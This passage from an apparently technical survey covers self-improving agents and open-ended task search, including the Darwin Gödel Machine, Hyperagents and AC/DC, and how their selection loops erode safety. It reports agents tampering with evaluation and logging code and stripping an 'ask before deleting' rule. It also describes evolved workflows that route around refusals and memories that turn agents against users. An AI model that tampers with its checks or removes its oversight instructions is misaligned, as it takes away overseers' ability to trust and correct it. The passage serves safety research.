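OMNI could only choose among tasks that its environments already allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* removes much of this limit by having a language model write the environment in Python. For the task of crossing a bridge with moving segments, the model writes code that builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the attempt when the robot falls off. It writes a separate function to check for success. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix the code.

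Once the language model confirms in a second query that the task is interesting, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from the skills of the robot that mastered the most similar earlier task. The archive records both successes and failures, and both affect which tasks come next. After one robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not include pushing. In the run that the paper shows in detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the language model rejected 1 as uninteresting.

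Training is slow, so the researchers also ran longer searches that assumed every task had succeeded. They measured variety by placing each task on a map divided into cells and counting the occupied cells. The full system filled significantly more cells than versions without the archive or without the model of interestingness, in three runs of each. It also produced more tasks counted as new, solvable and interesting, but a language model judged which tasks were interesting, as in the system itself, so this result is partly circular.

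The success checks are a weak point. When 50 people assessed the robots' performance, they agreed with the model-written checks 72.7% of the time. The archive therefore recorded some tasks as learned when a person would have called them failures, or the reverse. Later tasks built on these records.

### Tasks and models that evolve together

In the most recent work of this type, the learners evolve as well. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that keeps one archive of tasks and another of language models.

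The program makes each new model by merging two models fine-tuned from the same base. It blends their differences from that base and adds noise to the resulting weights. Every model then attempts all the active tasks and gets a skill vector, which has a one for each task it solved and a zero for each it failed. The program keeps the model with the best score. It fills the remaining places using a variant of the novelty-search measure, in which a model's score is its average distance from the nearest models that perform better. As in MAP-Elites, a mediocre model can survive, in this case by solving tasks that the stronger models can't.

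A large language model called the scientist writes the tasks, each with a question, an answer and scoring code. The program prompts it for a harder version, an easier version or a new variant of a parent task, depending on how many models solved the parent. A judge model compares the new task with the three most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't novel enough. The scientist then has to solve its own task, and the program later discards any task that no model can solve.

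Dai and colleagues report coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Averaged over four model families, groups of eight evolved models beat a single much larger model by 10.2 percentage points, but the groups had eight attempts at each question and the large model had one. Against an ordinary small model sampled eight times, the lead was 2.0 points, and the evolved group was behind in one of the four families. When the group had to give a single answer, it scored 7.2 points below GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

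Evolving the tasks raised coverage by 3.6 points compared with evolving models on a fixed set of generated tasks. Removing the novelty judge lowered coverage by about a point or less, a much smaller effect than removing the curriculum had in Voyager. Three expert reviewers rated 97.8% of a sample of the tasks as correct and 68.9% as unlike standard benchmarks, but only 37.8% as creative.

### How far the judge's alignment carries over

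In Voyager, OMNI and their successors, the model helps set the direction of the search, so its picture of what people want directly affects the results. This is probably the strongest argument that alignment carries over to the search loop. If safety training stops a model from proposing a harmful task, that task never enters the archive and nothing can build on it.

The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that a language model can recognise tasks people would find worthwhile, an ability that Zhang and colleagues attribute to pre-training on human writing, not to safety training, which comes later and does something different. People also write about poisons, heists and weapons because they find them interesting, so a model could predict human interest accurately and still steer the search towards danger. The main comparisons in these papers change the archive, the prompt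 or the model's ability. To test whether safety training carries over to the search, someone would have to run the same loop with judges that differ only in that training.

Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own judge, the model of interestingness. If someone trained a task generator to satisfy the judge, they write, its verdicts might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. Existing systems put little such pressure on the judge, since they only discard a rejected task and ask for another. In the *OMNI-EPIC* run, the judge rejected one task among 23, which suggests that the generator rarely proposed anything dull, but the same result would appear if the generator and the judge shared blind spots.

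A fixed judge may become less reliable as the archive moves into unfamiliar territory. Sheth and colleagues write this as a condition on R_t, the estimated risk at time t. If ε is the highest acceptable risk, a check made at time t fails to cover the future when R_t ≤ ε for one new artifact (the result of the search) but R_t > ε for a later one. They conclude that guidance has to change along with the system. The judge's weights are fixed, but its prompt includes recent material from the archive, and *OMNI-EPIC* suggests that this might let it generalise well beyond human data. That remains a hypothesis, since the 200-task run stayed with kicking balls, fetching objects and crossing platforms, all of which are familiar to a language model.

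A fixed judge also has an advantage, because developers can test it before the search begins and know that the same model will be in place at the end. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, consider it a limitation that agents in OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and Voyager cannot rewrite the mechanism that improves them. Dai and colleagues likewise see their fixed scientist as a constraint on exploration, and propose letting evolved models take over its role. This could widen the search, but the judge's dispositions would then depend on what the search had selected.

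### A harmful task that passes every check

A more basic problem is that the judge's instructions, like the definition of open-endedness, don't mention harm. OMNI's prompt for BabyAI describes interesting tasks only as sufficiently different from known ones, novel, diverse and worth learning. This is reasonable in a grid world, but Wang and colleagues note that people would need to add safety constraints to use Voyager on physical robots.

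A hypothetical case shows how this could go wrong under AC/DC's rules. Suppose the archive contains a task to determine whether a certain compound is poisonous, which is useful when screening medicines. Nearly every model solves it, so the program requests a harder version, and the scientist writes a task to identify which of four changes would make the compound less poisonous. Some generations later, the program picks this task as a parent and requests a new variant. The scientist then writes a task to identify which change would make the compound more poisonous without altering its other properties.

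The judge compares the new task with the three most similar ones, all about reducing toxicity, and correctly finds it novel. The scientist can solve it, the scoring code runs, and one of the merged models gets the answer right. The task enters the archive. The model that answered correctly can do something the higher-scoring models cannot, so its skill vector moves away from theirs and it becomes more likely to survive as a parent. Further rounds can then produce harder questions of the same type and models that answer them better.

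Every check worked as designed. The scientist might have refused to write the reversed question, which is a real safeguard with a well-trained model. But its prompt contained only the parent task, three reference tasks and a request for variation, and each step was small. Dai and colleagues report no such task and see no ethical concerns in their work, which is reasonable for small models answering test questions. The same filters would let the task through just as easily with much stronger models.

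### Asking the judge about safety

The search system could also ask the judge whether a task is harmful. Current models can often recognise when a question is about making something more poisonous, and one more query per task adds little overhead. Zhang and colleagues already propose retraining the model of interestingness on human verdicts as often as necessary, and the same procedure could collect verdicts about harm.

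A judgment that a task is dangerous would have to be handled differently from a judgment that it is boring. OMNI reduces a boring task's weight to a thousandth, so a thousand boring tasks together get about as much practice as one interesting task, if all have equal learning progress. That is harmless for boring tasks, but dangerous tasks must be excluded entirely, which makes safety a condition for entering the archive (a form of selecting for safety).

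The judge would also need to see more than the nearest tasks. In the example, the three nearest tasks made the new one look like a modest variation, but its lineage would have shown a drift from screening medicines to making poisons. Some tasks are harmful only in combination with skills already in the archive, or only outside the simulator. This wider context would matter more if OMNI-EPIC could write any code, as its developers plan, including code that downloads and modifies other software.

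Even rare errors add up over a long search. If 1% of 10,000 proposed tasks are harmful and the judge catches 95% of those, five still enter the archive, and each can become a parent of new tasks. Someone would therefore have to recheck old entries as the models improve.

Finally, researchers would have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Zhang and colleagues could compare their judge with an oracle because they had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were boring. To test a judge of safety in the same way, people would have to label harmful tasks in each new area the search reaches, including areas nobody anticipated when the run began.

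## Search over the design of agents themselves

In Voyager and OMNI, people wrote the scaffold around the language model, and it stayed the same during a run except for Voyager's skill library. Other systems search for the scaffold itself. Each candidate is a complete agent, which the evaluator scores by running it on a set of problems.

Three such systems come from overlapping teams that include Jeff Clune, who also worked on MAP-Elites and OMNI. The systems differ in how much the search can rewrite. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a fixed agent writes new agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent edits its own code. In Hyperagents, the search can also edit the procedure that decides what to edit.

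### A fixed agent that writes others

By 2024 researchers had designed many agents by hand, including some that reason step by step before answering and others that criticise and revise their own answers. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) pointed out that learned solutions have often replaced hand-made ones in machine learning, and they expected the same to happen with agents. Most earlier attempts to automate agent design had changed only the prompts. Their search instead covered whole agents written in Python, which can in principle express any design.

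In their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a language model called the meta-agent writes the new agents. It works within a framework of fewer than 100 lines that supplies basic functions, such as sending a prompt to a model. To define an agent, it only has to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. A round goes as follows:

1. The meta-agent reads the archive, which usually starts with a few hand-made agents and their scores.
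2. It describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code, and reviews the design twice to make sure that it is novel.
3. The outer loop runs the agent on a set of validation problems. If the code fails, the meta-agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The agent joins the archive along with its score.

Hu and colleagues tried this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. They used 20 small puzzles for the search and another 60 for the final test. GPT-4 served as the meta-agent for 25 rounds, and the agents it wrote ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The third round produced an agent that reasons its way to several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs often reused this pattern. The best agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, which were stepping stones because none had scored well when it first appeared: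 collecting varied feedback, having separate "experts" judge qualities such as simplicity, and simulating human feedback.

The discovered agents beat the best hand-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading comprehension benchmark and by 14.4 on a mathematics benchmark. Agents found on one set of mathematics questions also led by 25.9 and 13.2 points on two other sets. The comparison included majority voting, and the final tests used new questions. Still, 20 puzzles is a small set, and Gideoni and colleagues' scaffold searches produced lucky winners, which is a reason for caution about the exact margins. GPT-3.5 is also very weak by current standards, which left more for a scaffold to fix.

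The meta-agent writes every candidate, and a developer can study it before the search begins because its model and standing instructions stay the same throughout. Its prompt does change as the archive grows. Once the agents start to edit themselves, there is no longer a fixed agent that writes every candidate.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Gödel Machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a test. A coding agent changes its own code, and the outer loop measures the result on a benchmark. They reason that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

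The archive starts with one deliberately simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive, using the formula below.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one improvement. Its prompt asks for something that would help on any project, not a fix for the failed task.
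3. The parent receives the proposal, written like a feature request to a programmer, and changes its own code accordingly. The result is a child agent.
4. The outer loop tries the child on 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two then gets another 140.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The outer loop discards the others.

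For an agent i with score αᵢ, between 0 and 1, and nᵢ working children, the probability pᵢ of becoming the next parent is:

- sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(αᵢ − α₀))), with λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5
- hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)
- pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

The term s increases with an agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The term h reduces the weight of an agent that already has many children. An agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent, but every other agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen.

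Suppose the archive holds only two agents. Agent A solves 30% of its tasks and has no children, while agent B solves 50% and has five. Their values of s are 0.119 and 0.5, so on score alone the outer loop would pick B about four times as often. But B's weight is divided by six, which leaves 0.083, while A keeps its full 0.119. The outer loop therefore picks A with a probability of 59%. If A then produces a working child, its own weight halves to 0.060 and B becomes the favourite again. (A would already have been slightly ahead when B had four children.)

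### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each benchmark, producing one new agent per iteration. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and they used a subset of tasks that people had confirmed were solvable. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits and powered the agents on SWE-bench, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them on Polyglot.

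The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the best agent's lower score on the full benchmark probably means that its score on the 50 tasks was partly due to luck.

Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. The agents gained an editing tool that can show selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, did worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

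Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row copies the approach of Automated Design of Agentic Systems, with a fixed agent making all the changes. It achieved about 60% of the full system's improvement on both benchmarks, so self-editing helped, but most of the gain did not depend on it. Removing the archive reduced the improvement far more, because later versions then had to build on any bad edit. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap is probably more than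 chance, though it amounts to only five tasks.

Self-editing also often fails outright. Only 51.3% of the agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in both the fixed-editor and no-archive versions. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

To test whether the improvements depended on a particular model, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished scaffolds with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot hardly helped other models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot figures support this only weakly. Perhaps that scaffold mainly made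 up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

The evolved agents also did better than the starting agent on the benchmark that their search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked no better than its predecessor in the plain scaffold, but it solved three times as many tasks in a scaffold it had played no part in making. Testing a model before release therefore also tests the scaffold around it, and a search can find a much better scaffold after the test is over.

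### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing agents. This is plausible for coding but not for much else. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which does not teach it to modify its own code. The diagnosis step also limits the system, because people wrote its prompt for coding and the agents cannot change it.

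A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta-agent edits the program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta-agent has a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The meta-agent can look at earlier agents, their results and the number of iterations left. The outer loop is nearly the same as before, but the formula for choosing parents now uses the average score of the three best agents instead of a fixed midpoint of 0.5, so the standard rises as the archive improves.

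On Polyglot, Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it was not designed for coding. Its median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Roesner and Kohno (2026) later found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that the benchmark set-up of both systems left the answers where an agent could find them, though the models in the published runs may never have used them.

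A second experiment covered two very different tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes the scoring function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored agents on rewards for walking forwards, while the final test scored them on rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which is best done by jumping. The table gives the median test score over five runs of 100 iterations, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

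| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta-agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
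| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review looks larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero because it did not format its answers as required, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. Hyperagents clearly beat the unchanged Darwin Gödel Machine in both jobs, but its lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The result is still useful because the search made the adaptations that a person otherwise had to make for each new field.

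Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta-agents had become better at improving other agents. They moved hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots to a new job, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. They froze the meta-agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The median improvement was 0.0 with the original meta-agent and 0.630 with the evolved ones. Moving only the evolved meta-agent to the new job gave an improvement of 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so something in the editing procedure had carried over.

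The evolved code suggests what that was. One meta-agent had written a program that records every generation's score and calculates whether scores are rising or falling. It also kept notes. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, and generation 64 was better balanced. According to a later entry, the next attempt had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. The following edit set stricter conditions for acceptance.

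The advantage of starting with an evolved hyperagent seems to shrink with time. After 200 iterations in which the meta-agents could keep changing, runs that started with one reached 0.640 on the grading task, while runs that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not significant. The starting agent again failed on the answer format, so part of the early gain came from fixing that. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

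### Systems that followed

Later systems use much stronger models and allow more of the search loop to be modified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, changed how parent agents are chosen. It rates each agent by the pooled success rate of that agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends that search by letting the evaluator evolve too. In its coding experiments, tests still score the code, but a second agent also reviews it, and the search improves the reviewer alongside the coder. The reviewer stays fixed for a stretch of the search called an epoch. When the epoch ends, a rival replaces the reviewer only if it agrees better with a fixed set of known verdicts, such as whether a project accepted a piece of code.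 After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting passed 68.8% of the test tasks in a standard scaffold, 75.0% in the best scaffold from a search with fixed evaluators, and 82.1% in the best scaffold from the new system. At the high setting, it passed 83.0% in the standard scaffold and 85.7% in the new one, so the evolved scaffold adds less when the model reasons for longer. On Polyglot, with GPT-5.5, the new system reached 71.7% and the search with fixed evaluators reached 69.9%. Both are well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, though better models account for much of the difference.

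In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer share, so one edit can alter both an agent and the evaluator that judges it. The known verdicts guard against the agent and evaluator drifting together, but only on the qualities those verdicts cover.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) instead keeps the top layer fixed. The same model plays text games, rewrites the scaffold it plays with, and rewrites its strategy for rewriting the scaffold, but it cannot change the code that runs this last step. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four games of moderate difficulty but did not rise on NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Zhou concludes that a better scaffold cannot make up for what the model lacks. The paper also cites a recent evaluation, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution*, in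 which evolved scaffolds overfitted and sometimes did no better than giving the model more attempts.

### What stays frozen

The table shows what the search may change in the three original systems. "Checks" are those an agent runs on its own work, such as testing its code before submitting an answer.

| Part | Automated Design of Agentic Systems | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
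| Model weights | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Prompts | Editable in new agents; the meta-agent's are frozen | Editable, except the diagnosis prompt | Editable, including the meta-agent's |
| Tools | Editable, on top of frozen basic functions | Editable | Editable |
| Checks | Editable in new agents | Editable | Editable |
| Archive rules | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen, apart from a preliminary experiment on choosing parents |
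| Evaluator | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |

The developers describe their systems this way, but the boundary is less clear in practice. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines published logs and reports tampering with the surrounding machinery in all three systems. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings for Hyperagents, and code that records what an agent does accounted for 30% of those for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The final best agents still carried an average of 5.2 and 3.5 such changes, respectively. Some of the altered code may have been the agents' own copy, in which case the official scores would be unaffected. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper is inconsistent about what agents can modify, since the main text limits self-modification to the agent's own code but the ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses".

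The table matters for alignment because developers put safeguards in different rows. A tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from training and is stored in the weights. An instruction such as "ask before deleting files" usually goes into a prompt, and a rule that blocks dangerous commands goes into a tool. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, prompts and tools are ordinary files that the agent can rewrite.

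Suppose a developer adds the instruction about deleting files to the starting agent of a Darwin Gödel Machine run. Nobody is there to answer during the benchmark, so an agent that stops to ask fails the task. The diagnosis model reads the log, correctly identifies the pause as the cause, and proposes that the agent work without interruption. The parent then removes the instruction. The resulting child solves more tasks, enters the archive and becomes a likely parent, and all its descendants start from code without the instruction. The formula for choosing parents uses only the score and the number of children, so losing the instruction does not itself lower the child's chance of being chosen. An agent could also lose the instruction by accident, such as while shortening a long prompt.

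The outer loop only exchanges text with the model, so edits to the scaffold cannot change the model's weights. The same model answers in iteration 1 and iteration 80. This would no longer hold if agents could rewrite their own training code, which Zhang and colleagues propose as future work in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently when its prompt changes, and in these systems the scaffold determines nearly everything the model reads. The scaffold also determines what happens to the model's answers. If the model declines a request, an evolved scaffold might treat the refusal like a failed test and retry with a reworded request.

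A developer who wants an instruction to last therefore has to keep it where the agents cannot change it. Zhang and colleagues suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. They also consider building written principles into the agent from the start, but note that the system would need an incentive to keep them.

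## Whether a model's safety training survives selection

Selection can change how agents built on a model behave, even when the model's weights stay frozen. Safety training makes some of the model's answers likely and others rare, but a search keeps whichever answers score well, including rare ones. The kept answers shape later prompts, so behaviour that was rare at first can become common.

### Rare behaviour in a long search

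Suppose one in 1,000 candidates shows an unwanted behaviour, such as removing a safety check from the code. Someone who inspects 100 candidates before the search starts has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that a search of 2,000 candidates contains at least one case is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

This assumes that every candidate carries the same risk, independently of the others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula, in which each prompt i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour:

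risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They found that much of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce the behaviour. In an extreme case, one prompt in 1,000 always produces it and the others never do. A search that uses 2,000 prompts drawn at random then has an 86% chance of triggering it, but a search that uses one random prompt 2,000 times has only a 0.1% chance. An outer loop falls in between, because its prompts change gradually with the archive. If a lineage drifts towards the risky prompts, the chance of the behaviour could be much higher than the average rate suggests.

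### How a behaviour spreads

A single case of the behaviour matters more if the candidate has descendants. Suppose that 1% of an archive has the behaviour and that these candidates reproduce twice as often as the rest. The ratio of candidates with the behaviour to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every generation. After six generations it is 64 to 99, or 39% of the archive, and after seven it is 128 to 99, or 56%.

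This calculation assumes that each generation replaces the previous one, the advantage stays constant, children always inherit the behaviour, and no other candidate gains it through a new edit. It also uses averages, but chance matters when few candidates have the behaviour. If the archive holds 100 candidates and only one has the behaviour, that candidate has about a 14% chance of leaving no children in the first generation.

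The Darwin Gödel Machine adds new agents to its archive without replacing old ones, which slows the behaviour's spread considerably. Suppose one agent in an archive of 100 had the behaviour, agents with it were twice as likely to become parents, and the archive kept every child. The archive would have to grow to nearly 20,000 agents before half of them had the behaviour, and a run of 80 iterations is far too short for that. But a user normally takes the best agent, which can have the behaviour even if it is rare in the archive.

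An unwanted behaviour may spread because it raises the score, as when an agent stops asking for confirmation. It may also spread because it is in the same candidate as an unrelated improvement. Selection on the score does nothing to remove a behaviour that leaves the score unchanged. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated sushi restaurant, in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Two versions of the agent arrive in the same number of steps and earn the same score, but one knocks the sushi aside, and a rule based only on score and steps cannot distinguish them.

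Duan and colleagues ran a ten-generation loop of such updates in small grid worlds. With the ordinary score-based check, safety got worse at some point in 30.39% of runs. The figure fell to 0.43% when a language model also compared each update with an alternative that scored the same but behaved differently. The updates were short programs, so the experiment provides evidence about blind selection but little about a language model's trained dispositions.

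Selecting on a test of alignment has a related weakness, because harmful beliefs that score well can spread. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studied this in a simulation without language models. Each member of a population held a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value, and members with better test scores reproduced more. When score and value were unrelated, the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm rose from an expected 25% to about 35%. When the two matched perfectly, there were no such beliefs.

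### A limit on what selection can do

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit for the simplest kind of selection, in which a program draws n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that y is the answer kept. The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the kept answers. With natural logarithms,

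divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 for n = 10 to 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many earlier papers had treated the formula as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues assume that the n answers are independent draws from an unchanging model, that the number of possible answers is finite, and that no two answers have the same score. The bound is nearly exact when the model rarely repeats an answer, but it can also be far too high. If the model has only two answers and gives them equally often, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many draws the program makes.

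They also give the exact probability of keeping an answer:

q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. For an answer the model never gives, the two are equal and q(y) is zero. It also follows that selection can make an answer at most n times as likely, which can still make a rare behaviour common. If a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 answers always gets the highest score, the best of 1,000 answers will show it 63% of the time.

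This applies to one round of selection from one prompt. When the winner of each round goes into the next prompt, the bounds for the rounds add up. Seven rounds of choosing the best of 10 answers allow a divergence of up to 9.8 from a chain in which the program keeps a random answer each round, compared with up to 3.3 for choosing once from all 70 answers.

### Agents that retrained their own models

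*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for harm that arises as an agent changes itself. The paper covers changes to the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the fixed sequence of steps in which the agent calls the model). Only changes to the model alter its weights.

Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero, among other systems. In Absolute-Zero, a language model invents coding problems and trains itself on its attempts to solve them. Its creators started from versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues compared the models before and after this training and found that all of them had become less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, they saw its safety decline gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe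 answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

SEAgent operates a computer and trains on its own failures. In tests, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but followed the instructions and clicked on phishing links afterwards.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families under two self-training methods. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first and about 70–75% after 500 steps, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

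So self-training can weaken safety training even when, as in Absolute-Zero, the new data contain nothing openly harmful. This is not direct evidence about AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine, which leave the weights alone. It is more relevant to AC/DC, which merges and perturbs its models' weights, although merging differs from self-training. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that nobody can precisely roll back a weight change. A developer can restore a saved copy of the old model, but can't remove the harmful part of an update and keep the rest.

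### The same weights with a different memory

To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past work into strategies for later tasks. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and worked through SWE-bench problems for three rounds. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these strategies in the prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

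The strategies came from ordinary programming work, and the weights were the same in both tests. This is probably the clearest demonstration that trained dispositions can weaken without retraining. However, the comparison was with an empty memory, so the effect could come from the content of the strategies or from adding any long text about coding. When the prompt described the memories as references only and asked the model to decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%.

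A second experiment put memories of past cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance into the prompt. In one test, an agent that had earned good feedback for calming patients told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of the 40 test cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the result shows what misleading memories can do but doesn't measure how often they form. In a separate simulated run of 100 rounds, a service agent formed a misleading memory on its own when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to give refunds too freely, and its safety, which had been stable until then, collapsed at round 60.

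### Tools and workflows

To test tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of a pair, the agent could write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive file. In the second, careless use of that tool could do damage, for example because the file might contain paths that overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. This is a rate of unsafe behaviour and not a measured decline, so some of it may reflect carelessness that the models would have shown anyway. (In another test, agents rarely noticed malicious code that the researchers had hidden in software from the internet, but that involves an attacker and isn't misevolution in the sense used here.)

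The workflow experiment most resembles the outer loop. AFlow searches through a tree of possible workflows and scores each one by running it. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 iterations on coding problems with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and picked the workflow that performed best. The original workflow, a single call to the model, refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, while the selected workflow refused 5.6%. The success rate at producing harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

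The winning workflow contained nothing suspicious. It called the model three times, and a further step chose among the answers. That step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. Choosing among several answers could also remove most refusals. If three independent attempts each have a 36.3% chance of refusal, all three will refuse only 4.8% of the time. A workflow that prefers any answer to a refusal would therefore refuse 4.8% of the time, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts weren't independent, since some requests are more likely to draw a refusal than others, so the close match may be partly luck.

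A search that scored only coding ability produced a design that bypassed most of the model's refusals. Instructing the selection step to consider safety raised the refusal rate to 13.1%. The model was not very cautious to begin with, and these results come from one search on one benchmark.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

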